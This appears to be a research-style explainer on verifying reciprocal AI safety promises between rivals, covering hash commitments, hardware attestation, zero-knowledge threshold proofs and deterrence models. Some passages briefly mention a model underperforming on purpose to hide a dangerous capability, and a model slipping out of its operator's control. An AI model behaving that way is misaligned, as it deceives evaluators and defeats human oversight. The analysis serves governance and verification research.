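# Reciprocal AI safety commitments between rivals, and how to verify them without revealing capabilities

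## What rivals would promise and what they want to keep secret

A reciprocal AI safety commitment is a promise one party makes to a rival about how it will develop, test, report on or deploy AI, on condition that the rival makes a comparable promise and accepts comparable checks. The rivals can be states, chiefly the United States and China, or companies competing to build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

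The condition matters because a party that holds back alone can end up worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction unless their developers took precautions. A state that took the precautions while others did not would still face the danger, and would have weakened its own AI industry.

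Two developers, A and B, might each promise not to deploy a model that has not passed test X. If A then announces that its new model passed, B needs to know that A ran the test properly, that the tested model is the one now in use, and that A is not using an untested model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often change a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. A developer might also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model might do so itself, so that a dangerous ability appears to fall below the test's limit.

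B could test A's public product, but Baker and colleagues see several gaps in that approach. It would miss any model that A uses only in-house, and a dishonest developer might recognize the test from its wording or the sender's internet address and give better-behaved answers.

The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party checking it. Both terms come from a 1985 computer security paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. In a reciprocal deal, each side is both. A prover who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose rival B has a 95 percent chance of catching rival A swapping a model, but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center. If A cheated, it would use the hidden data center, so B's real chance of catching it is 20 percent.

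### Candidate promises

The table gives one example of each main type of promise. The tests and numbers in it are only illustrations.

| Safety commitment | Plain example | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Test every large model for help with biological weapons before releasing it | The test was sound, and the released model is the tested one |
| Incident reporting | Tell the other side within three days if a model slips out of its operator's control | No incident went unreported |
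| Capability threshold | Stop training any model that scores above an agreed level at automating AI research | No model above that level exists |
| Declaration of large training runs | Give notice before training a model on more than 10,000 AI chips | No comparable run is under way without notice |
| Security standard | Keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where no single employee can copy them | Staff follow the rule every day |
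| Approved models only | Run only models on an agreed list, for customers and for in-house research | Every running copy matches the list |

Much of the verification work is the same whichever of these promises the rivals choose. Baker and colleagues describe it as identifying which models, data and code a party used on a large scale, so that the verifier can run the agreed tests on them. By large scale they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so small projects would not be covered. This method suits security standards less well, because they concern how people behave around the model. Employees may be better witnesses for those, since they would notice if a company ignored a rule that affects their daily work.

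*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a way to declare training runs. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, offers a version of the approved-models promise in which a company commits that the model serving its internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in their adoption.

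A capability threshold can be based on measured ability or on a stand-in, such as the amount of computing used in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that restricts the scale of training, measured by computing, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Computing is easier to measure than ability, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfect check that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y, would not show that X or Y was the right threshold.

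China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Incident reporting is among the hardest promises on the list to check in full, even though it looks like the mildest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty using AI capabilities. A state can demonstrate a capability it has, but to show that it lacks one, it has to rule out every place where the capability might exist. Showing that no incident went unreported is hard for the same reason. Training is somewhat easier to check, because each party has a finite number of chips, and every chip-hour it accounts for leaves less room for hidden work.

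### What each side hides

The most obvious secret is the weights, since a rival who copied them would have the model. Training methods and data are nearly as obvious, because they let a competitor build its own. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), companies worry about losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, while states worry that an adversary will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. A state may therefore want to hide how much computing capacity it has, where the chips are and which of them serve its armed forces. Harack and colleagues note that an inspector who could find every chip at its declared address would greatly help an agreement on chips, but a military that depends on those chips would not want the addresses known.

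Rivals may also want to keep test results secret. A rival that sees a high score on a test of cyberattack skill learns what it may soon have to defend against, and a low score may expose a bluff. A list of failed questions is even more useful to the rival because it can show where a model's safeguards fail. Even a "pass" or "fail" reveals something about the score. If a verifier may repeatedly ask whether the model passed, with a different pass mark each time, seven answers are enough to find a whole-number score between 0 and 100, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases. An agreement would therefore have to fix how many questions the verifier may ask, as well as their content.

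The verifier wants to keep its test questions secret, just as the prover wants to keep its model secret. Harack points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a prover who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass them, which defeats the test's purpose.

Collateral disclosure is anything a check reveals beyond the answer to the agreed question. Harack and colleagues treat it as part of a wider tradeoff between transparency and security. They say this tradeoff disappears when the check reveals only compliance, or when the rival's spies already know everything the check might expose.

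### Rival states and rival companies

Harack and colleagues doubt that satellites and spying, which a state can use without its rival's consent, are enough to check compliance with AI rules. Satellite pictures show a data center's rough size, but not which of many kinds of work its chips are doing. A state that discovers a violation through spying may also keep it secret to protect its source. To learn more, a state needs its rival's cooperation, which no court can compel in practice. Punishment is also up to the states, which can leave the agreement, retaliate or impose sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian and reports apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, but leaves enforcement to them. A government can, however, bind companies on its own territory to its side of an agreement.

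A company can try a competitor's public products, but it needs consent to look any further. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Promises are easier to enforce between companies in the same country because both are subject to the same courts and regulators, though those courts can also strike the promises down.

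In the United States, the obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Collaboration that gives one company access to another's unreleased models carries more legal uncertainty. A court might see a joint pause as direct competitors agreeing when to bring products to market, according to a separate Lawfare article. A promise to run a test or report an incident is probably safer because it leaves each company free to set its own release dates.

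On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object to companies slowing down together, which a reciprocal promise requires, but not to a company deciding to slow down on its own.

A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks, such as backdoors and manipulated data. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'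 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking its contributors whether such cooperation needs an exemption at all.

### The basic tools

Several techniques from cryptography and chip design let a prover answer a question about secret data while keeping most or all of it hidden. The promise about test X can serve as an example for each.

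A hash commitment fixes a record now so that someone can check it later. A runs its model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives B the string on the day of the test. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string if the hash function is a sound modern one. If B later gets to examine the model under controlled conditions, it recomputes the string, and a match shows that A has not swapped the file. If the secret is short, such as a score from 0 to 100, B could hash every possible score and see which string matches, so A attaches a long random number to the score before hashing it.

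Fingerprints also make spot checks possible. Harack and colleagues describe a prover who fingerprints many records, then opens a small fraction that the verifier picks. If A has falsified 3 percent of its records and B picks 100 at random, B has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, since the chance of missing them all is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent.

A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the record is true. A signs its test report with a private key, a secret number only A holds, and B checks the signature with a matching public key. A cannot plausibly disown the report later unless it claims that someone stole the key.

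A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that runs code the chip's owner cannot read or alter, provided the chip is sound. Chipmakers sell this feature as "confidential computing." Both rivals first read the testing program. One then loads its model, the other loads its secret questions, and the program outputs only the score. Harack considers the technology adequate for commercial models but doubts that it would withstand a great power determined to break it.

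Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code, model or data it ran. When A's model is tested, the chip running it signs the model's fingerprint. When A deploys the model, the chips serving customers sign the fingerprint of the model they are running, and B compares the two fingerprints to check that they match. The scheme depends on the private key built into each chip staying secret, because anyone who extracts a key can forge statements.

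A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The usual teaching example involves a red ball, a green ball and a color-blind verifier. The prover wants to show that the balls differ without revealing which is red. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. A could similarly prove, without revealing the weights or the exact score, that the model with a given fingerprint scores above 80 on test X. B would still need another way to check that A deploys only that model.

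### Declaration, attestation and inspection

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists audits by people, hard-to-falsify software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection as ways to check a developer. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure. A rival deciding whether to accept a check would also find it useful to ask how much it must take on trust.

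With a declaration, the verifier takes the prover's word. Scher and Thiergart write that self-reported test results give "very little confidence" on their own. Declarations are still useful because they give the verifier a specific claim, rather than a vague suspicion, to check against satellite images or a whistleblower's account. If the prover signs the declaration, the verifier can later prove that the prover made it.

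With attestation, B relies on the hardware rather than on A's account of which model ran. B still has to trust that the chip is sound and that A has no other chips, since attestation can't reveal machines that don't send signed statements.

Inspection means that the verifier's own people or devices examine the site, the hardware or the model. It can expose what a prover left out, but it carries the greatest risk of collateral disclosure because people cannot forget on demand what they have seen. Harack and colleagues expect an inspector walking through a data center to learn little beyond its layout, equipment and wiring, which the inspector is there to check. Reading the code is riskier. There are also millions of AI chips in the world, too many for people to examine often and in detail. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors confirm the hardware at the start, return for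 occasional or random checks, and leave daily verification to monitoring and attestation.

### Kinds of evidence

No AI rivals have yet carried out a full agreement of this kind, so the evidence comes from several fields. Bargaining theorists can work out when two rivals would both gain from a verified promise, although their answers depend on estimated payoffs and detection rates. Cryptographers can prove how much a protocol reveals under stated assumptions, but the proof does not cover a flawed chip or an undeclared model.

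The arms control record is the best guide to what hostile states will accept when their security is at stake, but most of it concerns missiles and warheads, which are easier to count than computations. Laboratory experiments on warheads address a narrower question, whether a verifier can tell a real object from a fake without learning its design. Prototypes on AI hardware show what works and what resources it takes, but the partners testing them usually want the trial to succeed. Current exchanges between companies and between governments show what the parties will disclose, though they are likely to start with the least sensitive information.

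For measures nobody has tried, the evidence is expert judgement, which varies widely on some points. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates of what hardware-based checks between states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

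## When a checked promise is worth making to a rival

Before two rivals choose among these tools, each has to decide whether a checked promise would leave it better off than no promise. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly for weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arms races, like wars, are wasteful, because the two sides could agree in advance on the result a race would produce and keep the money. They argue that the main obstacle to such agreements is often having to let the other side inspect. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why the agreements are rare, since a state can show through inspections that it isn't cheating.

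### Enough access, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must expose cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learned, by attacking or by arming itself, than to keep the deal (the security requirement). Transparency therefore sets a minimum level of access, and security sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal works, even though both sides would gain from restraint. Their online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm, as they can in a reciprocal deal.

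Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programs had ended, the inspectors needed access to presidential palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. They also needed to question the security office that had concealed the programs and that guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

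In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see the cheating at once and react just as it would have without a deal, so the cheater would gain nothing from having signed. By this reasoning, the speed of AI progress alone does not rule out an agreement. Agreement is difficult because monitoring also reveals information unrelated to cheating, which is called collateral disclosure.

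How much a check discloses depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two features. Distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, affects how much access a verifier needs. Integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, affects how much else the verifier would see. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so the naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s could limit battleships without inspections. A plant that enriches uranium looks the same whether the fuel is for power stations or bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

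Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Agreements failed for almost every technology in it, including cyber weapons, drones and, from the 1970s, satellites. They expect AI to end up there too. They advise making rules about behavior, whose effects other states can observe, instead of rules about capabilities. But a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

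Their forecast is about limits on military AI, but many safety commitments would not need to separate military from civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have spared inspectors from having to tell a tank factory from a car factory by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost cars and trucks. A rule that every training run above a certain size must pass a safety test, whatever its purpose, avoids the same problem with much less loss, because the training can go ahead.

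Integration would still be a problem because, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026), one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. If verifiers can recognize a large training run, it would resemble aircraft and tanks in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, which are easy to identify but in use almost everywhere. States did agree to limit aircraft and tanks, with inspections restricted to certain places and times.

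### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a party gains G if it breaks its promise undetected and loses L if its rival detects the violation, both compared with keeping the promise. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is zero or less, so cheating does not pay, when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

With invented values of G = 30 and L = 60, the required chance of detection, p, is 30/90, or 1/3. A cheater would then gain 30 two times in three and lose 60 one time in three, for an average of zero. If the cheater lost only 10 when detected, p would have to be 3/4. If L stayed at 60 but G rose to 120 because a secret lead in AI had become more valuable, p would have to be 2/3.

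Much of the research on verification focuses on p and covers L only briefly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to detect and stop violations of AI agreements, leaves open what response would follow detection and what would make that response a deterrent. With no penalty, only certain detection would be enough. Daley proposes that the parties agree on consequences in advance, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets.

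The formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain, but a state caught after training a forbidden model may keep a copy. If it keeps its gain of 30 even when caught, and the penalty for being caught is still 60, the required chance of detection rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

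Detection can deter cheating even when it is far from certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to restrain their AI development. When detection is just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that broke the deal would still succeed about 68 percent of the time, but on average cheating would not be worth the risk. To reach that threshold, a verifier that starts with a 12-month window needs to make discoveries at an average rate of about 0.03 a month. A government that wanted to hold a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would need a rate about six times as high. The required rate also rises as the window shrinks.

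Monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating but reveal little enough that both sides still gain from the deal. Suppose monitoring at intensity m, between 0 and 1, detects cheating with probability m. Suppose also that disclosure harms each side by 40m and mutual restraint benefits each by 10. Neither side will accept harm greater than 10, so m can be at most 1/4. Deterrence requires m to be at least 1/3, so no deal is possible.

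If the loss from disclosure is halved to 20m, each side can accept any m up to 1/2, and every level from 1/3 to 1/2 supports a deal. At 1/3, each side gives up secrets worth about 6.7 in exchange for restraint worth 10. Raising the penalty L from 60 to above 90 could also have made the original deal workable, because the required detection would fall below 1/4. But heavy penalties are dangerous when the verifier can accuse an honest party by mistake.

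### Covert cheaters and honest faults

Cryptographers have a similar idea of deterrence. Many of their protocols assume either that the other party follows the rules while trying to learn extra information, or that it will do anything. Protecting against the second kind of party takes much more computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) define an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They think this describes many businesses, politicians and diplomats, who can't risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation. For a company, those losses may be a large part of L.

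Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of detecting any attempt to cheat, which they call the deterrence factor and which corresponds to p. In one protocol, two parties run a joint calculation on their secret data. One party sends several scrambled copies of the program, and the other unscrambles all but one to check them, then uses the last. If one of ten copies is false, the cheater escapes only when that copy is the one left unopened. With a second safeguard included, ten copies give a detection chance of about 90 percent and three copies give 50 percent. Three copies would be enough in the example above, which requires a detection chance of only 1/3.

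*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking AI treaties, applies the idea to states. A covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, unlike an openly hostile one, which can try as often as it likes. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks and sample records at random, instead of trying to make every violation impossible. If each violation has an independent 20 percent chance of being detected, a party that commits ten of them has an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once. In practice, the chances may not be independent. The draft warns that an attacker could rehearse on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only tricks that had worked reliably there.

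Accidents weaken deterrence because they can look like cheating. When a model's fingerprint fails to match, the prover may have swapped the model, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the testing software may have a bug. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, since otherwise a real cheater could blame an anomaly. Even a crash can count as cheating, because their basic definitions may treat a party that stops halfway as a cheater, on the grounds that an honest party can save its work to disk and resume. Under the treaty draft, the system is expected to screen millions of AI workloads a day, so a fault that affects one check in a million would produce an alarm every day.

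In the invented example, even the version with a workable deal fails if the verifier handles alarms carelessly. If the verifier cannot tell faults from violations and excuses half of the violations it finds, monitoring has to be twice as intense, at 2/3, and the loss from disclosure rises to 13.3, more than the gain from restraint. If the verifier instead punishes every alarm, and an honest party has a 10 percent chance of setting one off, that party expects to lose 6 of the 10 it gains from restraint. The remaining 4 is less than its loss from disclosure. Coe and Vaynman also find, more generally, that a modest rate of false alarms makes little difference to their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises.

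The draft proposes testing the equipment until both sides know its usual faults, and agreeing in advance on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, that ends by establishing whether the cause was error or malice. A verifier would then benefit from an accident, since every unexplained alarm would let it see more of the prover's records. The agreement would need to limit how far an investigation may go on weak evidence.

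### Who moves first

One way for rivals to exchange promises is to act at the same time, which suits one-time disclosures such as test results. Each side could send a hash commitment to its result before either reveals anything, so that neither can change its result after seeing the other's. One side could still read its rival's result and refuse to reveal its own. Aumann and Lindell note that no protocol can rule this out in general unless most of the participants are honest, which two rivals cannot assume about each other.

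A conditional promise takes the form "we will stay below this limit as long as you do", and some AI companies have clauses like this in their policies. The party making it gives up nothing until the rival responds, but each side may wait for the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, racing remains an equilibrium even when a deal would benefit both countries, because neither gains by holding back alone if it expects the other to race. A conditional promise also depends on evidence that the rival has met the condition, and a party that wants out can always say the evidence is too weak.

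Either side can end the waiting by acting first, but Baker and colleagues describe the risk that it will weaken its own industry while the danger from others remains. Acting first makes most sense when the step would be worth taking even if the rival did nothing, such as publishing a method for testing models. But a step that requires little sacrifice may not persuade anyone. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without a deal, so a rival has reason to discount disclosures that require no sacrifice.

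Dividing a commitment into small successive steps reduces what either side can gain by cheating at any one step. If a gain of 30 is split into ten steps of 3, and a cheater caught at any step still loses 60 because the rival cancels the whole arrangement, the required chance of detection falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent (3/63). This is the best case, because L shrinks as the steps run out and there is less future cooperation to lose, and one training run might deliver most of the gain at once. Small steps therefore suit promises that the parties carry out repeatedly, such as testing and notification, better than a promise never to train one decisive model.

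Repeated checks also disclose more over time. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the United States and the Soviet Union limited this disclosure in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by agreeing to end intrusive inspections after a set period, after which each side would rely on its own intelligence.

### Leaders and laggards

The example so far assumes that both sides value restraint equally, at 10, but in an AI race one side is usually ahead. If restraint were worth 10 to the laggard and minus 5 to the leader, no level of monitoring would produce a deal, even if it revealed nothing about either side's capabilities.

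Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would tell each other about their largest training runs in advance. He thinks both might want it if they expect development to continue, doubt that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and would otherwise face costly emergency efforts to catch up after a surprise. If a lead can become permanent, the laggard would welcome a warning, but the leader would be giving away part of its advantage. Scher and Thiergart make the related point that the United States may not need cooperation if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserve its lead.

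The main argument for expecting rivals to keep an AI agreement is that a race is dangerous for the winner too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this argument in response to critics who say the temptation to defect would be too strong. In its simple model, an uncontrolled race may end in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems. The more an agreement reduces that risk, the less attractive it is to abandon.

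Whether the leader should prefer a deal depends heavily on its estimate of the risk. As an invented example, suppose the leader values a safe outcome under a deal at 0, winning the race safely at 20, and a catastrophe at −180. If the deal removes the risk entirely, the leader should prefer it when it thinks the chance of catastrophe without a deal is above 10 percent (20/200). If the deal removes only half of the risk, that threshold rises to about 18 percent. Two governments with the same lead could reasonably make opposite choices because they disagree about the danger.

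A leader therefore has no reason to sign if it expects to keep a lasting lead without a deal and sees little shared danger that the deal would reduce, unless the rival offers something else in return. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that wants superiority should still want it at the lowest cost, and that the savings from a deal leave room for generous terms. A leader might accept an agreement that preserved its lead.

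The laggard would then have less reason to accept. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. A laggard may also want to hide how weak it is. Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how depleted its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

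Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to describe a conflict in which both sides benefit from cooperating but each wants the best terms for itself. When one side has a large lead, advance notice of training runs should be easier to agree on than a capability threshold, because notice lets both sides keep developing without having to decide whose position a limit would freeze.

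### Whether better monitoring helps

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because information that confirms compliance can also give the verifier a military advantage. In August 2026 Daley extended the argument to AI, where he thinks several familiar problems make one another worse.

A series of reports on total chip use might show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. The rival could combine these with satellite pictures, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific publications, and could store the data for later analysis by more capable AI. A careful prover therefore judges each disclosure by the worst use anyone might eventually make of it, and restricts what it shares.

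Less data leaves the verifier less certain. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. No instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable, as the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban showed. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the original fear of spying. Daley describes this feedback loop and concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

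The invented example can reproduce the effect. In the version where a deal exists, the disclosure cost is 20m. A new AI tool doubles the chance of detection at every level of monitoring, so the minimum m falls from 1/3 to 1/6. But the tool also extracts more secrets from the same data, which raises the disclosure cost to 80m. The maximum m then falls from 1/2 to 1/8, which is below the minimum, so no deal is possible. If the cost had risen only to 40m, the maximum would have been 1/4 and the deal would have survived. A better tool helps only if the disclosure needed for a given chance of detection does not rise too much.

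Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability: an agreement should keep the finding on compliance separate from everything else the monitoring picks up, both technically and in how the monitoring body works. The inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state which attackers they had in mind and test what leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough, as the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq shows. Daley calls it a conjecture that anyone can achieve filterability for advanced AI computing against a hostile state.

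Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that effective verification can turn strategic deadlocks into workable compromises, and they expect that a few years of serious work could make rules on data center computing verifiable, even if developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology. Their scheme combines special-purpose monitoring hardware with a data center that both sides have checked, where computations can run on secret data without revealing it.

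The treaty draft describes a similar design, in which devices on a data center's network fingerprint its traffic. Spot checks on the records run in a sealed environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format.

This is a strong reply to Daley for questions about a declared model. Suppose the verifier asks once a week whether the model in use is the one that passed test X. It receives at most 52 yes-or-no answers a year, and if nearly all of them are "yes", they contain very little information. More powerful AI cannot extract secrets that the answers do not contain, although the timing of the answers might reveal when a new model arrives. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge proof can limit what its output reveals.

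His argument is stronger for promises that depend on there being no hidden computing. To check those, a verifier has to look for undeclared chips using inventories, power data and visits to suspicious sites, which expose far more than a yes-or-no answer would.

Governments that use privacy-preserving tools also have to decide how much doubt they will accept, and opponents of a deal can cast doubt on the tools. Daley wants tests with agreed assumptions about attackers, disclosed funding and independent replication, so that anyone who demands more access has to point to a weakness the tests found. He expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not end it.

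## Cryptographic proofs about AI models and what they leak

A zero-knowledge proof comes close to the kind of check Daley wants, since it gives the verifier an answer and hides the rest of the data. It works only for questions that the rivals can express as an exact calculation. A developer can prove that the model with a given fingerprint produced a certain output from a certain input. By combining many such proofs, the developer can show that the model scored at least 80 on test X. Proving that the model was trained by an agreed procedure is much harder. The developer cannot prove that the model is safe unless the rivals agree on a calculation to stand for safety.

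### A threshold proof, step by step

Suppose test X has 100 multiple-choice questions about handling dangerous requests, and A has promised to deploy only models that answer at least 80 correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that fits this case. The two sides first agree on the model's architecture, the scoring rule and the range of acceptable results. A then sends B a hash commitment to the weights. B chooses the questions only after receiving it, so A cannot tune the model to them.

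A later has to prove facts about individual weights, so an ordinary file hash would not be enough. A common solution is a Merkle tree, in which A hashes small pieces of the file, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one string remains. To open one piece, A supplies it with the neighboring hashes on the way up, and B checks that they lead to the same final string.

Next, A runs the model on the questions and turns the calculation into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. A language model mostly multiplies and adds, so a step such as y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is already an equation. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the parties agree on a table of correct input and output pairs, and A proves that every pair it used is in the table. The equations use whole numbers that wrap around to zero when they reach a large prime, p, so A usually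 has to round its weights first.

B cannot check billions of equations and must not see the values in them. Most proof systems for large models use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the method. For example, suppose A claims that four secret numbers add up to 17. The numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the formula f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1.

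1. A adds up the two values of y, leaves x open, and sends B the result, 5 + 7x. B checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 12, add up to 17.
2. B picks a random x, say 10, for which the line gives 75. A sends f(10, y) = 32 + 11y, and B checks that 32 + 43 = 75.
3. B picks a random y, say 4, for which the new line gives 76. A opens its fingerprint to show that f(10, 4) really is 76.

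If A had claimed 18, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so A could get away with the lie in that step only if B happened to pick the point where the false line crosses the true one. With p near 2^64, the chance of that is about one in 18 billion billion. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

In this basic form, the messages would reveal something about the secret numbers. Zero-knowledge versions hide the secret numbers behind fresh random ones while still letting B run the checks. A can also replace B's random picks with a hash of everything A has sent so far, which turns the exchange into one file that B can check without A's help.

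A final constraint can check that the score meets the pass mark of 80. If k is the number of correct answers, A proves that it can write k − 80 as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄, where each b is 0 or 1. If k is 87, the difference is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4. If k is 79, the difference is −1, which wraps around to p − 1. A cannot write that number with five binary digits, because they only go up to 31. B learns that the digits exist but not their values, so it cannot tell a score of 80 from a score of 100.

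Liang and colleagues treat the score as public, so this comparison would be an addition to their protocol, but it should require little extra computation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a proof, taking less than a second, that two sets of outputs match to at least a set degree. That proof does not cover the model run that produced the outputs, and proving the run takes most of the computation.

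### What the proofs cost

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, February 2024) demonstrated a general method for proving test results on small models, including image classifiers and a small language model. The paper proved each answer separately and described how a second proof could combine the answers and disclose only the final accuracy. The same year, a system called zkLLM produced proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters, or weights. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

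Proving has become much faster since then. The table uses speeds that *Sable* (2026) reports for itself and two other systems. The estimates for test X assume 100 questions of 1,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. They also assume that proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and to the number of parameters used for each one.

| System | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token | Estimated time for test X on one processor | Hides the weights |
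|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 | 3.5 days | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 | 1.6 hours | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 0.48 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 2.1 hours | No |

Newer hardware accounts for part of the gain. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which is about 0.6 on the same scale.

At these speeds, two rivals could prove an occasional test, but proving every reply to every customer would be much harder. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged the cost to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer at once, keep a record, and produce a proof later if someone challenges the answer. The system described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies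 on repeating computations, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if they became practical.

Proofs about AI models take so many computing resources mainly because AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the system processes the model one layer at a time.

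### Proving a sample of the work

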